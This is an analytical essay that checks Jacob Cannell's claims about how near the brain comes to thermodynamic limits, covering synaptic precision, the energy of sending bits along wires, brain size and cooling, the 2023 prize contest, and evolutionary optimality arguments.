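Cannell based his choice of eight bits partly on artificial neural networks, which seem to need five to eight bits per weight while they are learning. Learning changes each weight through many small, noisy corrections, and a weight with too few bits can't record them. He also cited measurements of about five bits at synapses in the hippocampus. He conceded that most synapses are well below eight bits and that some may have only one. But energy rises so steeply with precision that the most precise synapses would account for most of the average energy per synapse.

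That concession weakens his case more than he suggests. If one synapse in ten worked at eight bits and the rest at five, the average minimum would be about 7,500 carriers, or 750 electronvolts. The energy per vesicle would then be more than a hundred times the minimum.

The best-known measurement of synaptic precision comes from *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, in which Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015) used electron microscopy to reconstruct a block of rat hippocampus measuring 6 by 6 by 5 micrometres. Many synapses there sit on spines, small knobs on the dendrites, and bigger spines generally have stronger synapses. Occasionally one axon connects to two spines on the same dendrite. Both synapses have received the same spikes and belong to the same cell, so if experience determines their strength, they should be equally strong.

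The two spines were nearly the same size. In 17 such pairs, some from two other rats, the typical variation within a pair was about 8%, compared with 39% when one axon connected to spines on different dendrites. The largest spines were 60 times the size of the smallest. With 8% variation, an observer can tell two sizes apart 69% of the time if one is about 17% bigger than the other. About 26 steps of 17% cover a 60-fold range, and 26 distinguishable sizes correspond to 4.7 bits. The true number of bits could be higher, because errors in measuring the spines add to the apparent variation.

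A later analysis, *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal*, gives a lower estimate of 1.9 to 3.4 bits per spine in several mammals, or about 4 to 10 distinguishable states. Neither study supports eight bits as a typical value. Bartol's pairs matched equally well whether the spines were small or large, so they provide no evidence of a special class of very precise synapses, although a sample of 17 pairs could easily miss one.

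These figures describe how precisely a synapse stores its strength. Cannell's calculation depends on the precision of a single multiplication, which is much lower because most spikes fail to release a vesicle. Bartol and colleagues calculated how many spikes it would take for the average response to settle to within 8%. If a spike releases a vesicle with probability p, the number is (1 − p)/(p × 0.083²). When p is 20%, this is 581 spikes, which would take almost ten minutes at one spike a second. They write that the stored strength can't be read out from a single spike. They suggest that this may save energy, since a long-term memory requires the synapse's structure to be stable but doesn't require each spike to convey the synapse's strength accurately.

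This exposes a more basic problem with Cannell's calculation, which treats the carriers as independent even though the thousands of molecules in a vesicle all arrive together or not at all. At a success rate of 20%, the random variation in the response is √(0.8/0.2), or twice the average response. With 100,000 independent ions, it would be about 0.3% of the average. Putting more molecules in the vesicle, or letting in more ions when it arrives, does not reduce the variation caused by failed releases, so the extra ions do not give the synapse eight-bit precision on each spike.

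Cannell could reply, correctly, that a neuron adds up signals from thousands of synapses, so the errors average out. This explains how a brain can work with unreliable synapses, but not why each successful transmission uses so many ions. The errors would average out just as well if every synapse let in fewer ions, as long as each signal still stood out from the other noise in the cell.

Cannell's own account of deep learning also points to fewer ions. In a reply to a reader in the prize thread, he wrote that the AI industry had moved from 32-bit numbers to 16 and then towards 8, and would probably end up at about 4, "similar to the brain". By his formula, four bits take 256 carriers. He thinks the stored weight needs more precision than the signal passing through the synapse, but a synapse can store a precise weight in its size and its proteins without moving 100,000 ions at every spike.

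Yudkowsky then asked whether this could really be the most efficient way for a physical system to think. Cannell said he was not certain that synapses multiply almost as efficiently as physics allows, even for irreversible computing. He did believe that they make a reasonable trade-off between energy, size and speed. This is easier to defend, but it is no longer a claim that a synapse is within a factor of ten of a known minimum.

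### A digital multiplier

Even a task that needs eight bits can use digital signals instead of analog ones. In *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, DaemonicSigil calculated that digitally multiplying two 8-bit numbers has a minimum energy of less than 0.32 electronvolts, because the two inputs contain 16 bits and erasing each bit takes about 0.02 electronvolts. This digital minimum is 20,000 times less than the analog minimum for the same precision. DaemonicSigil added that if the brain needs some randomness, getting it need not use much energy, since a device that takes in random bits from the surrounding heat can recover some.

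Cannell called the estimate nonsense because it ignored the energy needed for a reliable bit and the design of any buildable multiplier, including its wires. He is right that 0.32 electronvolts describes an ideal machine. An ordinary 8-bit multiplier discards about 512 bits per multiplication. Erasing them would take nearly 10 electronvolts at the Landauer limit, or 512 at Cannell's one electronvolt per reliable bit. If the wires used another ten times as much, as Cannell assumes, the total would be over 5,000 electronvolts, close to his analog figure.

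Cannell's own estimate for a digital synapse is higher still. He thinks it would take 10,000 to 100,000 transistors to do everything a synapse does, including storing and updating the weight. If each transistor used 10 electronvolts, including wiring, one operation would take 100,000 to a million electronvolts, more than the 88,000 that a real synapse uses to release a vesicle.

If that is right, a synapse compares well with conventional digital circuits at eight bits. At lower precision, though, an analog device needs far less energy. Going from eight bits to four cuts the number of carriers it needs by a factor of 256, while a digital multiplier, whose size grows roughly with the square of the number of bits, shrinks only about fourfold. Cannell estimates that analog and digital devices use about the same energy near eight bits. Synapses seem to store four or five bits, so they should be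 compared with an analog device that uses a few hundred to a thousand carriers, and by that comparison they look much less efficient.

### Why most spikes fail to release anything

Neuroscientists mostly ask whether a synapse could send more bits per ATP by being stronger, weaker or more reliable, and they take ions and membranes as given.

A synapse that fails to transmit most of the spikes it receives is probably wasteful if it is the axon's only contact on a cell. BioNumbers' *Information speed arriving at- and transmitted from- synapse* quotes a calculation from a 2012 review by Harris, Jolivet and Attwell. An axon that fires four times a second can carry 32 bits a second in the timing of its spikes. If a quarter of the spikes release a vesicle, 6.8 bits a second get across, at about 24,000 ATP per bit. If every spike released one, all 32 bits would get across, and each would take slightly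 less energy, 20,500 ATP. Counting the axon's energy would strengthen the case for reliability, because the axon has to charge its membrane whether or not a vesicle is released.

Failures make more sense when an axon contacts the same cell in several places, because one vesicle is then enough to signal a spike and any others are mostly redundant. The review predicts that the most efficient release probability falls as the number of contacts rises, and experiments on the cortex and hippocampus found this pattern. BioNumbers' *Probability of release of vesicle at synapse* gives the averages shown below. The chance that at least one contact succeeds is calculated from them, assuming that contacts act independently.

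| Contacts on the same cell | Release probability at each | Chance that at least one succeeds | Average vesicles per spike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 70% | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.25–0.4 | 68–87% | 1–1.6 |
| About 10 | 0.1 | 65% | 1 |

The cell notices roughly the same share of spikes in each case, and the axon uses about one vesicle per spike to achieve it.

*High-Probability Neurotransmitter Release Sites Represent an Energy-Efficient Design* seems to support the opposite conclusion. It compares two kinds of nerve terminal and finds that the one with the higher release probability (0.33 against 0.11) releases about twice as many neurotransmitter molecules per ATP. In its model, efficiency peaks at a release probability of about 0.76. But this measure of efficiency counts molecules released, and a molecule that repeats a message adds little information. For a single contact, reliable release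 is more efficient under both approaches.

Savtchenko, Sylantyev and Rusakov (2013), in *Central synapses release a resource-efficient amount of glutamate*, combined recordings from two types of rat synapse with computer simulations and concluded that both types release the amount of glutamate that produces the most current per molecule. This partly answers Yudkowsky, since a synapse that released fewer molecules would get less current from each one. It doesn't explain why the receiving cell should need so much current.

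### Stronger synapses send more but waste energy

In *Energy-Efficient Information Transfer by Visual Pathway Synapses*, Harris, Jolivet and colleagues (2015) ran a direct test by varying that current at the synapse through which cells in the eye pass signals to the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. In slices of rat brain, they stimulated the incoming axons with spike trains that other researchers had recorded from retinal cells responding to natural scenes. They then used dynamic clamp, in which a computer injects current into a cell to imitate a synapse of any chosen strength, to vary the strength from a small fraction of normal to twelve times normal. They calculated the energy used from the amount of sodium the cell would have to pump out.

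At normal strength, only 19% of incoming spikes made the receiving cell fire, and only 18 of the 94 bits arriving each second got through. A stronger synapse could pass on about four times as much. But energy use rose faster than information, so at twelve times normal strength the cell got less than half as many bits per ATP. In six of the ten cells, efficiency was highest at normal strength, and in three more the optimum was between half and three times normal. The average optimum was 0.90 times normal, or 0.75 if the energy of the receiving cell's spikes is included. With only ten cells, neither figure differs significantly from normal strength.

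The experiment isolated one unusually strong synapse and blocked inhibitory signals, so the group repeated the test one step further along the visual pathway, where each axon from the thalamus has only a small influence on its target cell in the cortex. Harris, Engl and colleagues (2019), in *Energy-efficient information transfer at thalamocortical synapses*, simulated a cortical cell with about 2,800 background inputs and measured how much information it received from one axon that made three contacts. The axon supplied only about half a bit a second, but the information per unit of energy again peaked at the synapses' normal strength. Recordings from cells in brain slices gave a similar result. When the simulation left out inhibition, the peak moved to slightly below normal strength.

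Stone (2026), in *Efficient coding predicts synaptic conductance*, offers a mathematical explanation for the shape of these curves. In his model, a very weak synapse loses its signal in noise, while in a strong one, energy use grows in proportion to strength but information grows only with the logarithm of strength. The model accounts for 77% of the variation in efficiency in the retinal experiment, with no parameters fitted to the curve. However, it assumes that efficiency peaks at the normal strength, so it explains how efficiency falls on either side of the peak but not why the peak is there.

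Stone's model also gives 3.58 bits per spike, which corresponds to a signal about 142 times as powerful as the noise. 142 independent carriers would be enough for such a signal, by the same square-root rule that Cannell uses. At 0.1 electronvolts each, they would use 14 electronvolts.

These experiments are good evidence that natural selection, or each cell's own adjustments during development, set the synapse to a sensible strength. But they changed only that strength, so the optimum they found is the best one for the cell as it is, and the cell still uses a lot of energy. The 2015 experiment gave an estimate of about 20 million ATP for one spike in the receiving cell. At the most efficient strength, with 3.9 spikes and 18.3 bits a second, this is 4.4 million ATP per bit, or more than 100 million times the Landauer limit.

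### Does thinking need all these multiplications?

Another reader objected to the comparison with multiplication. Scientists can model a synapse as a multiplier, he argued, but that doesn't mean the brain needs the multiplication. Simulating the particles of a gas might take 10^15 operations a second, but nobody would say that the gas performs those operations. Unlike the gas, a synapse does contribute to thought, but we don't know how much of its activity is necessary. Engineers can often remove many connections from an artificial neural network, or train a smaller network to imitate it, with little change in what it does. The reader expected that many neurons could be removed from a brain in the same way.

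He also compared the synapse to a logic gate on a 1980s chip. An analysis of that gate might show that it needed all the energy it used, but a redesigned, smaller transistor would use far less.

Cannell replied that the pruning argument would apply equally to a student's first neural network running on a graphics chip. That network may be full of useless connections, and the chip may spend much of its time multiplying by zero. Engineers still rate the chip by how many operations it can perform and treat the wasted ones as a fault in the software. Cannell wanted to rate the brain's hardware the same way. The reader answered that a chip can multiply any numbers it is given, while nobody can give a brain a list of numbers and get back 10^15 products a second. Cannell thought this overlooked the brain's strength, its ability to rewire itself into a circuit that suits the task.

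Separating hardware from software is reasonable and protects Cannell's estimate from the pruning objection, but it also narrows what the estimate can show. A minimum energy per synaptic operation limits machines that copy the brain synapse by synapse, but a machine that produced the same results with a hundredth of the operations could use a hundredth of the energy without breaking that limit. The separation also doesn't justify the ion count, because a synapse's precision is part of the hardware.

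Harris and colleagues cite evidence that after an animal learns a movement, about 85% of the synapses of one type in the cerebellum are switched off, which greatly reduces the energy used there. The synapse they tested is only modestly strong, which loses information but saves energy. They compare this to a technique in chip design in which engineers remove the less important connections, accepting slightly less accurate results to save power.

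## Must it cost energy to move a bit along a wire?

Cannell's ion count covers what happens at a synapse but leaves out the energy needed to carry signals between synapses. He thinks wiring uses most of the energy in any densely packed computer. By volume, brains and chips are both mostly interconnect, meaning the axons, dendrites or metal wires that link their computing elements. If moving a bit takes some minimum energy per millimetre, a brain must use a lot of energy on its wiring, and so must a machine with as much wire.

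### A wire as a row of tiles

In *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell divides a wire into tiles, each as long as an electron's quantum wavelength. That is about 1 nanometre at an energy of 1 electronvolt and 3 to 4 nanometres at 0.1. He treats each tile as a tiny computer that only takes a bit from the left, overwrites the bit it held before and presents the new one on the right. Overwriting is a form of erasure, so every tile has to use the 0.1 to 1 electronvolt he assigns to a reliable bit.

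One electronvolt per nanometre is 160 femtojoules per millimetre, which Cannell rounds to 100. At 0.1 electronvolts per nanometre, which he thinks would require complex error correction, he gets 10. (With his own longer tiles, the figure would be about 4.) Real chip wires lose roughly 10 to 100 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, so the model seems to fit very well.

He then applies the model to the brain, which he estimates has 10^18 nanometres of axon and dendrite, or a million kilometres. If each stretch carries 10 bits a second on average, the minimum power is

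10^18 × 10 × 10^-19 = 1 watt.

With lower data rates or less reliable signals, the minimum would be about 0.1 watts. Neither input is well established. When McCaslin (2018) added up the brain's fibres for AI Impacts in *Brain wiring*, she found that few of the underlying numbers existed. The data rate may also be too high. Lennie's corrected rate is 0.23 spikes a second, and the highest figure from Faisal and Laughlin's simulated axon is 3.5 bits per spike. At those values, each stretch carries less than one bit a second, and the minimum falls to 0.08 watts. Levy and Calvert estimated that the cortex uses 3.5 watts on long-distance communication, which is within an order of magnitude of Cannell's minimum at 10 bits a second, but not at the lower rate.

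Cannell also compares the model with an older estimate by Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist who works on nanotechnology. In a comment on Steven Byrnes's *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* (2023), he derives about 5 femtojoules per millimetre for a myelinated axon from Merkle's essay on the limits of the brain. That is about an eighth of the 38 femtojoules calculated earlier from Harris and Attwell's data, and half the lowest value in Cannell's own range. He considers the estimate consistent with the model because a myelinated axon is much wider than the smallest possible wire, and the extra width saves energy. For the thinnest axons he gives about 100 femtojoules, compared with 57 for the thinnest axon that channel noise allows.

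A computer's layout matters because moving bits farther takes more energy. A large graphics chip fetches data from memory about 3 centimetres (3 × 10^7 nanometres) away. One pass through a brain-sized network would require moving roughly 10^15 bits that far. At 10^-19 joules per bit per nanometre, this takes 10^15 × 3 × 10^7 × 10^-19 joules, or 3 kilojoules, so a hundred passes a second would draw 300 kilowatts. The brain avoids most of this by storing each connection strength in the synapse that uses it, so only the neurons' outputs, about 10,000 times fewer values, have to travel far. This part of Cannell's argument holds even if the tile model is wrong, because real chip wires do lose about that much energy.

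### Does every nanometre hold a separate bit?

Byrnes, who has a doctorate in physics, denies that the energy needed to send a bit must grow with distance. He gives the deliberately silly example that all the digital data on Earth travels around the sun every year using almost no energy. He allows that low-noise communication might sometimes need up to 20 k_BT per bit, about half an electronvolt, but this would be the total for the whole journey, regardless of its length.

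Cannell accepts that a tile could in theory move a bit along without erasing anything, but he thinks noise rules this out in practice. A tile that only passes on its bit also passes on any noise it has picked up, while a tile that overwrites itself with a clean copy removes the noise at every step. He cites a mathematical result by Siamak Taati that reversible arrays of simple elements quickly forget their contents in the presence of noise. In the *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency* thread, he also argued that a wire needs about one electronvolt to deliver a reliable bit. Treated as two half-length wires, it needs two electronvolts, because the first has to deliver the bit to the second, and we can keep halving until we reach single tiles.

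Byrnes replied that the voltage rises together along the whole of a short wire, so the wire doesn't hand a bit along in this way. Suppose a transistor raises the voltage of a 100-micrometre wire over a tenth of a nanosecond. At half the speed of light, a signal crosses the wire in less than a picosecond, which is less than a hundredth of the time the voltage takes to rise. Copying a bit has a minimum energy only if the two bits might have differed beforehand, and neighbouring nanometres of this wire never differ. He said Cannell's argument was like treating every atom in a memory chip's capacitor as a separate bit, so that changing one bit of memory would take billions of erasures.

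Cannell answered that a wire does hold different bits in different places, because a sequence of them moves along it. This is true of long cables, but each bit there is much longer than one of his tiles. If a cable carries 160 billion bits a second at close to the speed of light, each bit takes up about 1.9 millimetres of cable, or 1.9 million nanometres.

### Charging a wire

According to Byrnes's post, how a metal wire carries signals depends only on its resistance, capacitance and inductance per unit length. One wire might have many electrons and another fewer but more mobile ones, but if those three values match, the two wires lose the same energy. He therefore sees no role for the wavelength of an electron.

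To send a bit on a chip, a transistor connects the wire to one of two fixed voltages, zero or about half a volt, and another transistor responds at the far end. The wire and the metal around it form an unwanted capacitor, and changing its voltage by V loses energy of CV², where C is the capacitance. Byrnes takes the capacitance per metre as ten times the electric constant (8.85 × 10^-12 farads per metre), or 8.9 × 10^-14 farads per millimetre. At half a volt, each change loses 22 femtojoules per millimetre. Only about half of the bits in a message differ from the one before, so the average is 11 femtojoules per bit. His estimate of the capacitance allows for some future progress. A commenter found measurements of about 1.5 × 10^-13 farads per millimetre for the best wires in one of Intel's manufacturing processes, which would give 19 femtojoules per bit.

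Half a volt is far more than the wire needs, but it helps the transistors block current. An ordinary transistor does this with an energy barrier, and heat lifts some electrons over it. At room temperature, the leak shrinks at most tenfold for every 60 millivolts, so half a volt can reduce it by a factor of about 200 million. Byrnes calculates the noise on a wire as √(k_BT Z f), where Z is the wire's impedance and f is the range of frequencies in use. With 100 ohms and 3 gigahertz, the noise is 0.035 millivolts, so a signal of 0.7 millivolts would be twenty times stronger. Energy loss grows with the square of the voltage, so a half-volt signal loses (500/0.7)², or about 510,000, times as much energy, which Byrnes rounds to six orders of magnitude. He says chips waste this energy because using the same voltage for wires and switches is by far the easier design.

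Short wires may not allow the full saving. By Byrnes's formula, a 100-micrometre wire at 0.7 millivolts would use only about half a k_BT per bit, far below the 20 k_BT that he thinks reliable communication might take. If each bit needed Cannell's full electronvolt, the wire would have to run at about 6 millivolts, and the saving would be about 7,000-fold. The entire wire would still use only one electronvolt per bit, while the tile model requires up to 100,000.

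Cannell objected that Landauer's analysis sets a minimum energy for a bit but no minimum voltage, so a low-voltage bit needs more electrons, about 100 of them at 10 millivolts. He doubted that a very thin wire could supply enough. Byrnes had already described a thin wire inside a grounded metal tube ten times as wide, with a vacuum between them. At 10 millivolts, this wire needs 0.0012 femtojoules (7.5 electronvolts) per millimetre, whatever its diameter, and each millimetre would hold about 1,500 extra electrons. It would therefore meet Cannell's requirements for a reliable bit at less than a thousandth of his lowest figure for energy per millimetre. The extra electrons would be a small addition to the tens of millions of mobile electrons per millimetre in even a 1-nanometre-thick copper wire.

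### A cable below the limit

Ege Erdil, another reader, found the tile model suspicious but thought that it matched real wires too well to dismiss, and he wanted to see an actual cable that broke Cannell's limit. DaemonicSigil had begun with a calculation from information theory. Over a frequency range Δf, thermal noise has a power of k_BTΔf. If x is the signal power divided by the noise power, the most bits a line can carry per second is Δf log₂(1 + x), so each bit needs at least

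k_BT · x / log₂(1 + x).

As the signal gets weaker, this falls towards the Landauer limit, k_BT ln 2, for a line of any length. Erdil pointed out that the same calculation would apply to a beam of light and that it ignored the resistance of metal. DaemonicSigil then used power losses in coaxial cables to estimate that a bit needs about 1 k_BT per foot. Cannell's lower figure is about 4 k_BT per nanometre.

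The commenter spxtr, who works in nanoelectronics, chose a stiff coaxial cable called LDF5-50A. At 5 gigahertz, it loses 10.9 decibels over 100 metres, so if 1 watt goes in, 10^-1.09 watts, or 81 milliwatts, comes out. (spxtr wrote 94, which barely affects the result.) The other 919 milliwatts turn into heat. At 370 kelvin, the thermal noise is 2.6 × 10^-11 watts, so the arriving signal is about 3.2 billion times stronger. The cable can therefore carry 5 × 10^9 × log₂(3.2 × 10^9), or about 1.6 × 10^11 bits a second. Dividing the heat by the bit rate and by 100,000 millimetres gives 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, about 170 times less than Cannell's lower figure.

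Erdil found this fairly convincing. He noted that the energy per bit keeps falling as the input power falls, although the bits also arrive more slowly. With the corrected loss, a bit could in principle cross all 100 metres using about 8 k_BT of energy.

Cannell had said that he would change his mind at once if someone found an ordinary wire known with confidence to use less than 2 femtojoules per bit per millimetre. spxtr's figure is a calculated capacity, so it doesn't strictly meet this test, which required a measurement. Cannell cited commercial cables that use about 1 to 5 femtojoules, but spxtr replied that these figures include the electronics at both ends, and that a manufacturer's rating of "less than 1 watt" gives only an upper bound. Cannell also suggested that the usual loss figures might leave out the energy needed to accelerate electrons for each bit. DaemonicSigil pointed out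 that measured losses already include every such effect.

Cannell replied mainly that he had never meant the limit to cover every wire. *Brain Efficiency* exempts optical and superconducting links, and he considers coaxial cable, like optics, far too bulky to connect parts inside a chip. In his comment on Byrnes's post, he regretted calling the wire energy "fundamental" and said he had meant a trade-off between energy, size and speed for devices a few nanometres across. He also suggested that carbon nanotubes, in which electrons travel much further between collisions, might get below the figure, using about 0.1 femtojoules per millimetre, but would be slower than copper.

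| Wire | Femtojoules per bit per millimetre |
|---|---|
| Tile model, 1 electronvolt per nanometre | 100 |
| Tile model, 0.1 electronvolts per nanometre | 10 |
| Thinnest bare axon that noise allows (one spike) | 57 |
| Myelinated axon, from Merkle's essay | 5 |
| Chip wire at 1 volt, Byrnes's formula | 44 |
| Chip wire at 0.5 volts, Byrnes's formula | 11 |
| LDF5-50A coaxial cable, 1 watt input | 0.06 |
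| Byrnes's vacuum cable at 10 millivolts | 0.0012 |
| Chip wire at 0.7 millivolts, Byrnes's formula | 0.00002 |

The coaxial cable shows that no general law requires 10 femtojoules per millimetre. But as DaemonicSigil acknowledged, it is weak evidence about wires inside chips. Those wires are much shorter than the signal's wavelength, so the transistor has to charge the whole wire to send a bit, which is why Cannell's numbers fit them well.

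### Why the tile model fits real chips

Cannell thinks the fit is strong evidence for his model, particularly because he calculated the energy before looking up the measurements. But Byrnes's formula fits equally well, though it treats the wire completely differently. Byrnes attributed the agreement to coincidence, made more likely by dimensional analysis, since formulas built from similar physical quantities often give answers of similar size.

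Byrnes's formula and Cannell's model happen to give similar energies at around 1 volt, which is near where chips operate. With Byrnes's capacitance, charging a chip wire to 1 volt takes 0.55 electrons per nanometre. Cannell's model has about one electron at 1 volt per nanometre. At a tenth of a volt, Byrnes's formula gives 0.44 femtojoules per millimetre and Cannell's gives 10, so a test at low voltage could tell them apart, while measurements of ordinary chips can't.

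Cannell also adjusts the model to suit the wire. For wires on a chip he uses tiles of 1 nanometre and up to an electronvolt per tile. For thick cables he uses longer tiles, based on how far an electron travels between collisions (about 40 nanometres in copper), and bit energies closer to the Landauer limit. He has a reason for each choice, but together they allow predictions from about 0.07 to 160 femtojoules per millimetre, a range wide enough to match many wires.

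Another commenter on Byrnes's post traced the tiles to the engineers Ralph Cavin and Victor Zhirnov, whom Cannell often cites. They were describing a hypothetical processor with switches packed as tightly as physics allows. Each switch has to send its output to about four others, and the connecting wire must hold enough electrons for every receiver to have a good chance of detecting one. The energy this takes happens to be about the same per tile of wire as per tile of switch. For longer wires, Cavin and Zhirnov use the ordinary capacitance formula. The commenter concluded that Cannell had mistaken a convenient approximation for a description of how signals travel.

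Cannell replied that thin axons and chip wires use similar energy per bit, even though evolution and engineers worked with different materials, and he doubts that this is a coincidence. The capacitance formula suggests an explanation. Per millimetre, an axon 0.1 micrometres wide has about 35 times the capacitance of a chip wire, because its membrane is thin and has a large area. But its signal is about 100 millivolts instead of 500, which reduces the energy 25-fold, so the two differences nearly cancel. The voltages may have a common cause, since transistors and ion channels are both switches that heat can open by accident. If so, the similarity in energy comes from a limitation of these switches, which better ones could remove.

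### Switches that work on millivolts

Byrnes learned this way of thinking from Eli Yablonovitch, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, who directed a research centre on low-energy electronics with $50 million from the US National Science Foundation. Byrnes attended one of the centre's conferences in 2013. His 2023 post lists several ways to close the gap between the voltage wires need and the voltage switches need.

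One approach is to keep ordinary transistors and put a tiny converter in front of each to turn a small voltage into a large one. The converter could be two linked blocks of piezoelectric material, which changes shape under a voltage and produces a voltage when squeezed. A group at IBM worked on this design but seems to have abandoned it. The converter could also use layers of ferroelectric material, which can amplify a voltage under some conditions.

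Engineers could also replace the transistor. The barrier in a transistor has to stop single electrons, so its height is one electron's charge multiplied by the voltage. The same voltage would exert a thousand times as much force on a microscopic mechanical arm carrying the charge of 1,000 electrons, so the arm could open and close a contact at a much lower voltage. Such arms tend to stick and wear out. Other devices use quantum tunnelling, though Byrnes isn't certain that these work even in theory. Others use a magnet to change the resistance of a connection. These magnetic switches are fast, but the known ones don't differ enough in resistance between on and off.

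Byrnes thinks at least some of these ideas are sound physics, but he is "not particularly holding [his] breath" for any of them. A commercial version would have to work billions of times on one chip, be compatible with every other manufacturing step and not cost too much. Cannell predicted that any idea that succeeded would do so by being reversible in some way, which would put it outside his limit on conventional hardware.

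Byrnes and Cannell expect similar things from chip wires in the near future, but they disagree about why progress is hard. If Byrnes is right, the obstacle is the lack of a good millivolt switch, which someone could invent. His physics is better supported than Cannell's, but turning a working laboratory prototype into a processor would take much more work.

### Could a smaller brain save energy?

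Shorter wires would save energy without any new kind of switch. Cannell estimates that the brain is 10 to 100 times wider than its parts require. The upper figure assumes that every wire has a cross-section of 1 square nanometre. The brain's 10^18 nanometres of wire would then fill 10^18 cubic nanometres, a millionth of the brain's actual volume, so the brain could be 100 times narrower (the cube root of a million). Real axons can't be nearly this thin, because channel noise limits them to a minimum of about 0.1 micrometres across, but a machine's wires might be.

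Cannell argues that heat limits the shrinking. He starts from the Stefan–Boltzmann law, which gives the temperature at which a perfectly black object radiates a given power from each square metre of its surface:

T = (M/σ)^(1/4),

where M is the power per square metre and σ is 5.67 × 10^-8. He takes the brain's output as 10 watts and its surface as 0.01 square metres. This makes M 1,000 watts per square metre and T about 364 kelvin, or 91 °C, which he describes as hot enough to boil the blood without active cooling. Making the brain ten times narrower at the same power would raise M a hundredfold and the temperature to about 1,150 kelvin. At a hundred times narrower, it would reach about 3,600 kelvin.

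Cannell's figure for the brain's surface area is too small. A sphere of 1,200 cubic centimetres, about the volume of a human brain, has a radius of 6.6 centimetres and a surface of 0.055 square metres, more than five times Cannell's figure. (The folds of the cortex would add more, but they mostly face each other.) With the correct area, Cannell's formula gives 238 kelvin, or −35 °C, at 10 watts and about 10 °C at 20 watts, so a brain floating in empty space would be too cold at either power.

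John Wentworth, another reader, pointed out in the prize thread that the formula is also the wrong one for a brain. Brains and chips lose heat mainly by contact with something cooler, such as blood or a metal heat sink, and the flow through each square centimetre is proportional to the temperature gradient. Suppose a brain shrinks to half its width and its wires use nearly all its energy. The wires are half as long, so the power halves. The surface is a quarter as large, so twice as much heat must pass through each square centimetre. But the heat has only half as far to travel, so the same temperature difference drives twice the flow, and the brain gets no hotter. Wentworth was not highly confident that this would work in practice.

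Cannell replied that he had used the black-body temperature only to show how hot the brain would get without cooling, and that the size argument wasn't central to his case. His better objection was that shortening the wires doesn't reduce the energy that synapses use. If wires and synapses each use half the power, a brain a tenth as wide would still use 55% as much. By Wentworth's reasoning, the temperature difference between brain and blood would then grow 5.5-fold, from at most about 2.5 °C to about 14 °C. That would kill an animal with blood at 37 °C, but an engineer could use colder coolant. Byrnes suggested that even living brain tissue grown in a vat could have coolant at 1 °C.

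Cannell added that coolant has to enter through the surface, and that as a machine gets smaller, its surface area falls faster than its heat output. This limits how small a machine can be for a given pump and coolant. He agreed that the brain is far from the limit of what cooling technology can do, but stressed that pumping also takes energy, which an animal has little of. The constraint on the brain's size therefore seems to come largely from its being part of an animal.

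Shrinking would also save less than the few orders of magnitude that Cannell suggests, because his minimum for synapses is about the same as for wires. If each needed the same power, removing the wires entirely would save only half. Even if the wires needed 1 watt and the synapses 0.1, removing the wires would cut the total only elevenfold.

### The 2023 prize contest

Most of these arguments took place in a contest that Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel started in the spring of 2023. He was impressed by Cannell's analysis and puzzled that so few people discussed it. Since he couldn't judge the physics himself, he offered $250 for a serious check of the technical claims, and Cannell offered to match the money. Entrants could discuss what the claims meant for AI, but only technical points counted. Gietelink Oldenziel said he would reward entries for moving the debate forward, whoever turned out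 to be right.

The thread grew to more than a hundred comments and became heated. Byrnes left after a long exchange in which he thought each man kept using his own model to reject the other's claims. spxtr also gave up, calling the tile model a crackpot theory, and Erdil criticised spxtr for dismissing it without a proper argument. The coaxial cable calculation came after that criticism.

Gietelink Oldenziel announced the results on 24 July 2023 in *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*. Erdil, DaemonicSigil and Byrnes each won $150, funded by Cannell, Gietelink Oldenziel and Eli Tyre. Erdil won for pressing both sides to identify exactly where they disagreed, DaemonicSigil for the calculations on erasing a bit, and Byrnes for his patience and knowledge. The announcement also reproduced spxtr's cable calculation in full, although spxtr did not win a prize.

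The award was a layman's judgement of who had contributed most, so it is weak evidence about the physics. It is more telling that Gietelink Oldenziel, who was at first sympathetic, came to doubt Cannell's view. He wrote that he had not realised how far it departed from established physics, and that the tile model was probably invalid. He thought Cannell should at least detail the model's claims and submit them to peer review. He still found many of Cannell's points about the trade-offs in designing brains and computers sensible.

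## Does natural selection give reason to expect an optimal brain?

Someone who accepts all these measurements can still argue that the brain must be close to the best possible design, because evolution has had hundreds of millions of years to improve it. The argument has four steps.

1. The human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest.
2. Food was usually scarce, so animals that needed less of it left more offspring.
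3. The energy that neurons use varies between animals, partly because of their genes.
4. Over many generations, natural selection has therefore removed most of the waste.

Nobody disputes the first step. For the second, *Neocortex saves energy by reducing coding precision during food scarcity* (Padamsey, Katsanevaki and colleagues, 2022) cites experiments showing that hungry fruit flies shut down the nerve pathways that form long-term memories. When experimenters switched these pathways back on, the flies could form memories again, but fewer flies survived. The third step also has some support from flies. *Information and Efficiency in the Nervous System* (Sengupta, Stemmler and Friston, 2013) reports that light-sensitive cells without a potassium channel called Shaker use almost twice as much energy as cells with it. A single gene encodes this channel.

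Even small energy savings should matter for natural selection. If spikes use a tenth of the brain's energy, a mutation that cuts the energy per spike by 10% saves 1% of the brain's energy, or 0.2% of the body's. In a population of 10,000 breeding adults, selection generally outweighs chance once a mutation raises the number of offspring by more than about 0.005%. The energy saving is forty times that percentage, so selection could favour the mutation even if only a small part of the saved energy led to extra offspring.

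Simon Laughlin and the neuroscientist Peter Sterling make a more detailed case in their book *Principles of Neural Design* (2015). They try to derive many features of the brain from a few rules for saving energy and space, such as sending information at the lowest acceptable rate and keeping wires short. Balasubramanian draws on a similar range of evidence, from the size of brains to their mixture of spikes and graded signals. If one pressure explains many unrelated features, that explanation is more convincing than a separate one for each.

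David Wolpert says in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020) that the brain's huge energy use justifies a presumption that evolution has highly optimised it. But he also says that scientists understand the brain's computation too poorly even to state the problem precisely. The presumption is compatible with his doubts about how close neurons come to the Landauer limit, because selection can optimise neurons only within the designs that evolution can reach.

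### What would count as evidence

An optimality model is evidence only if its predictions could have turned out wrong. Researchers should decide what the cell is supposed to maximise, and what it can't change, before they look at the results, and the model should predict something they can measure. Harris and colleagues came close to this standard in their experiments on synapses, because they chose bits per unit of energy as the objective and then measured where it peaked.

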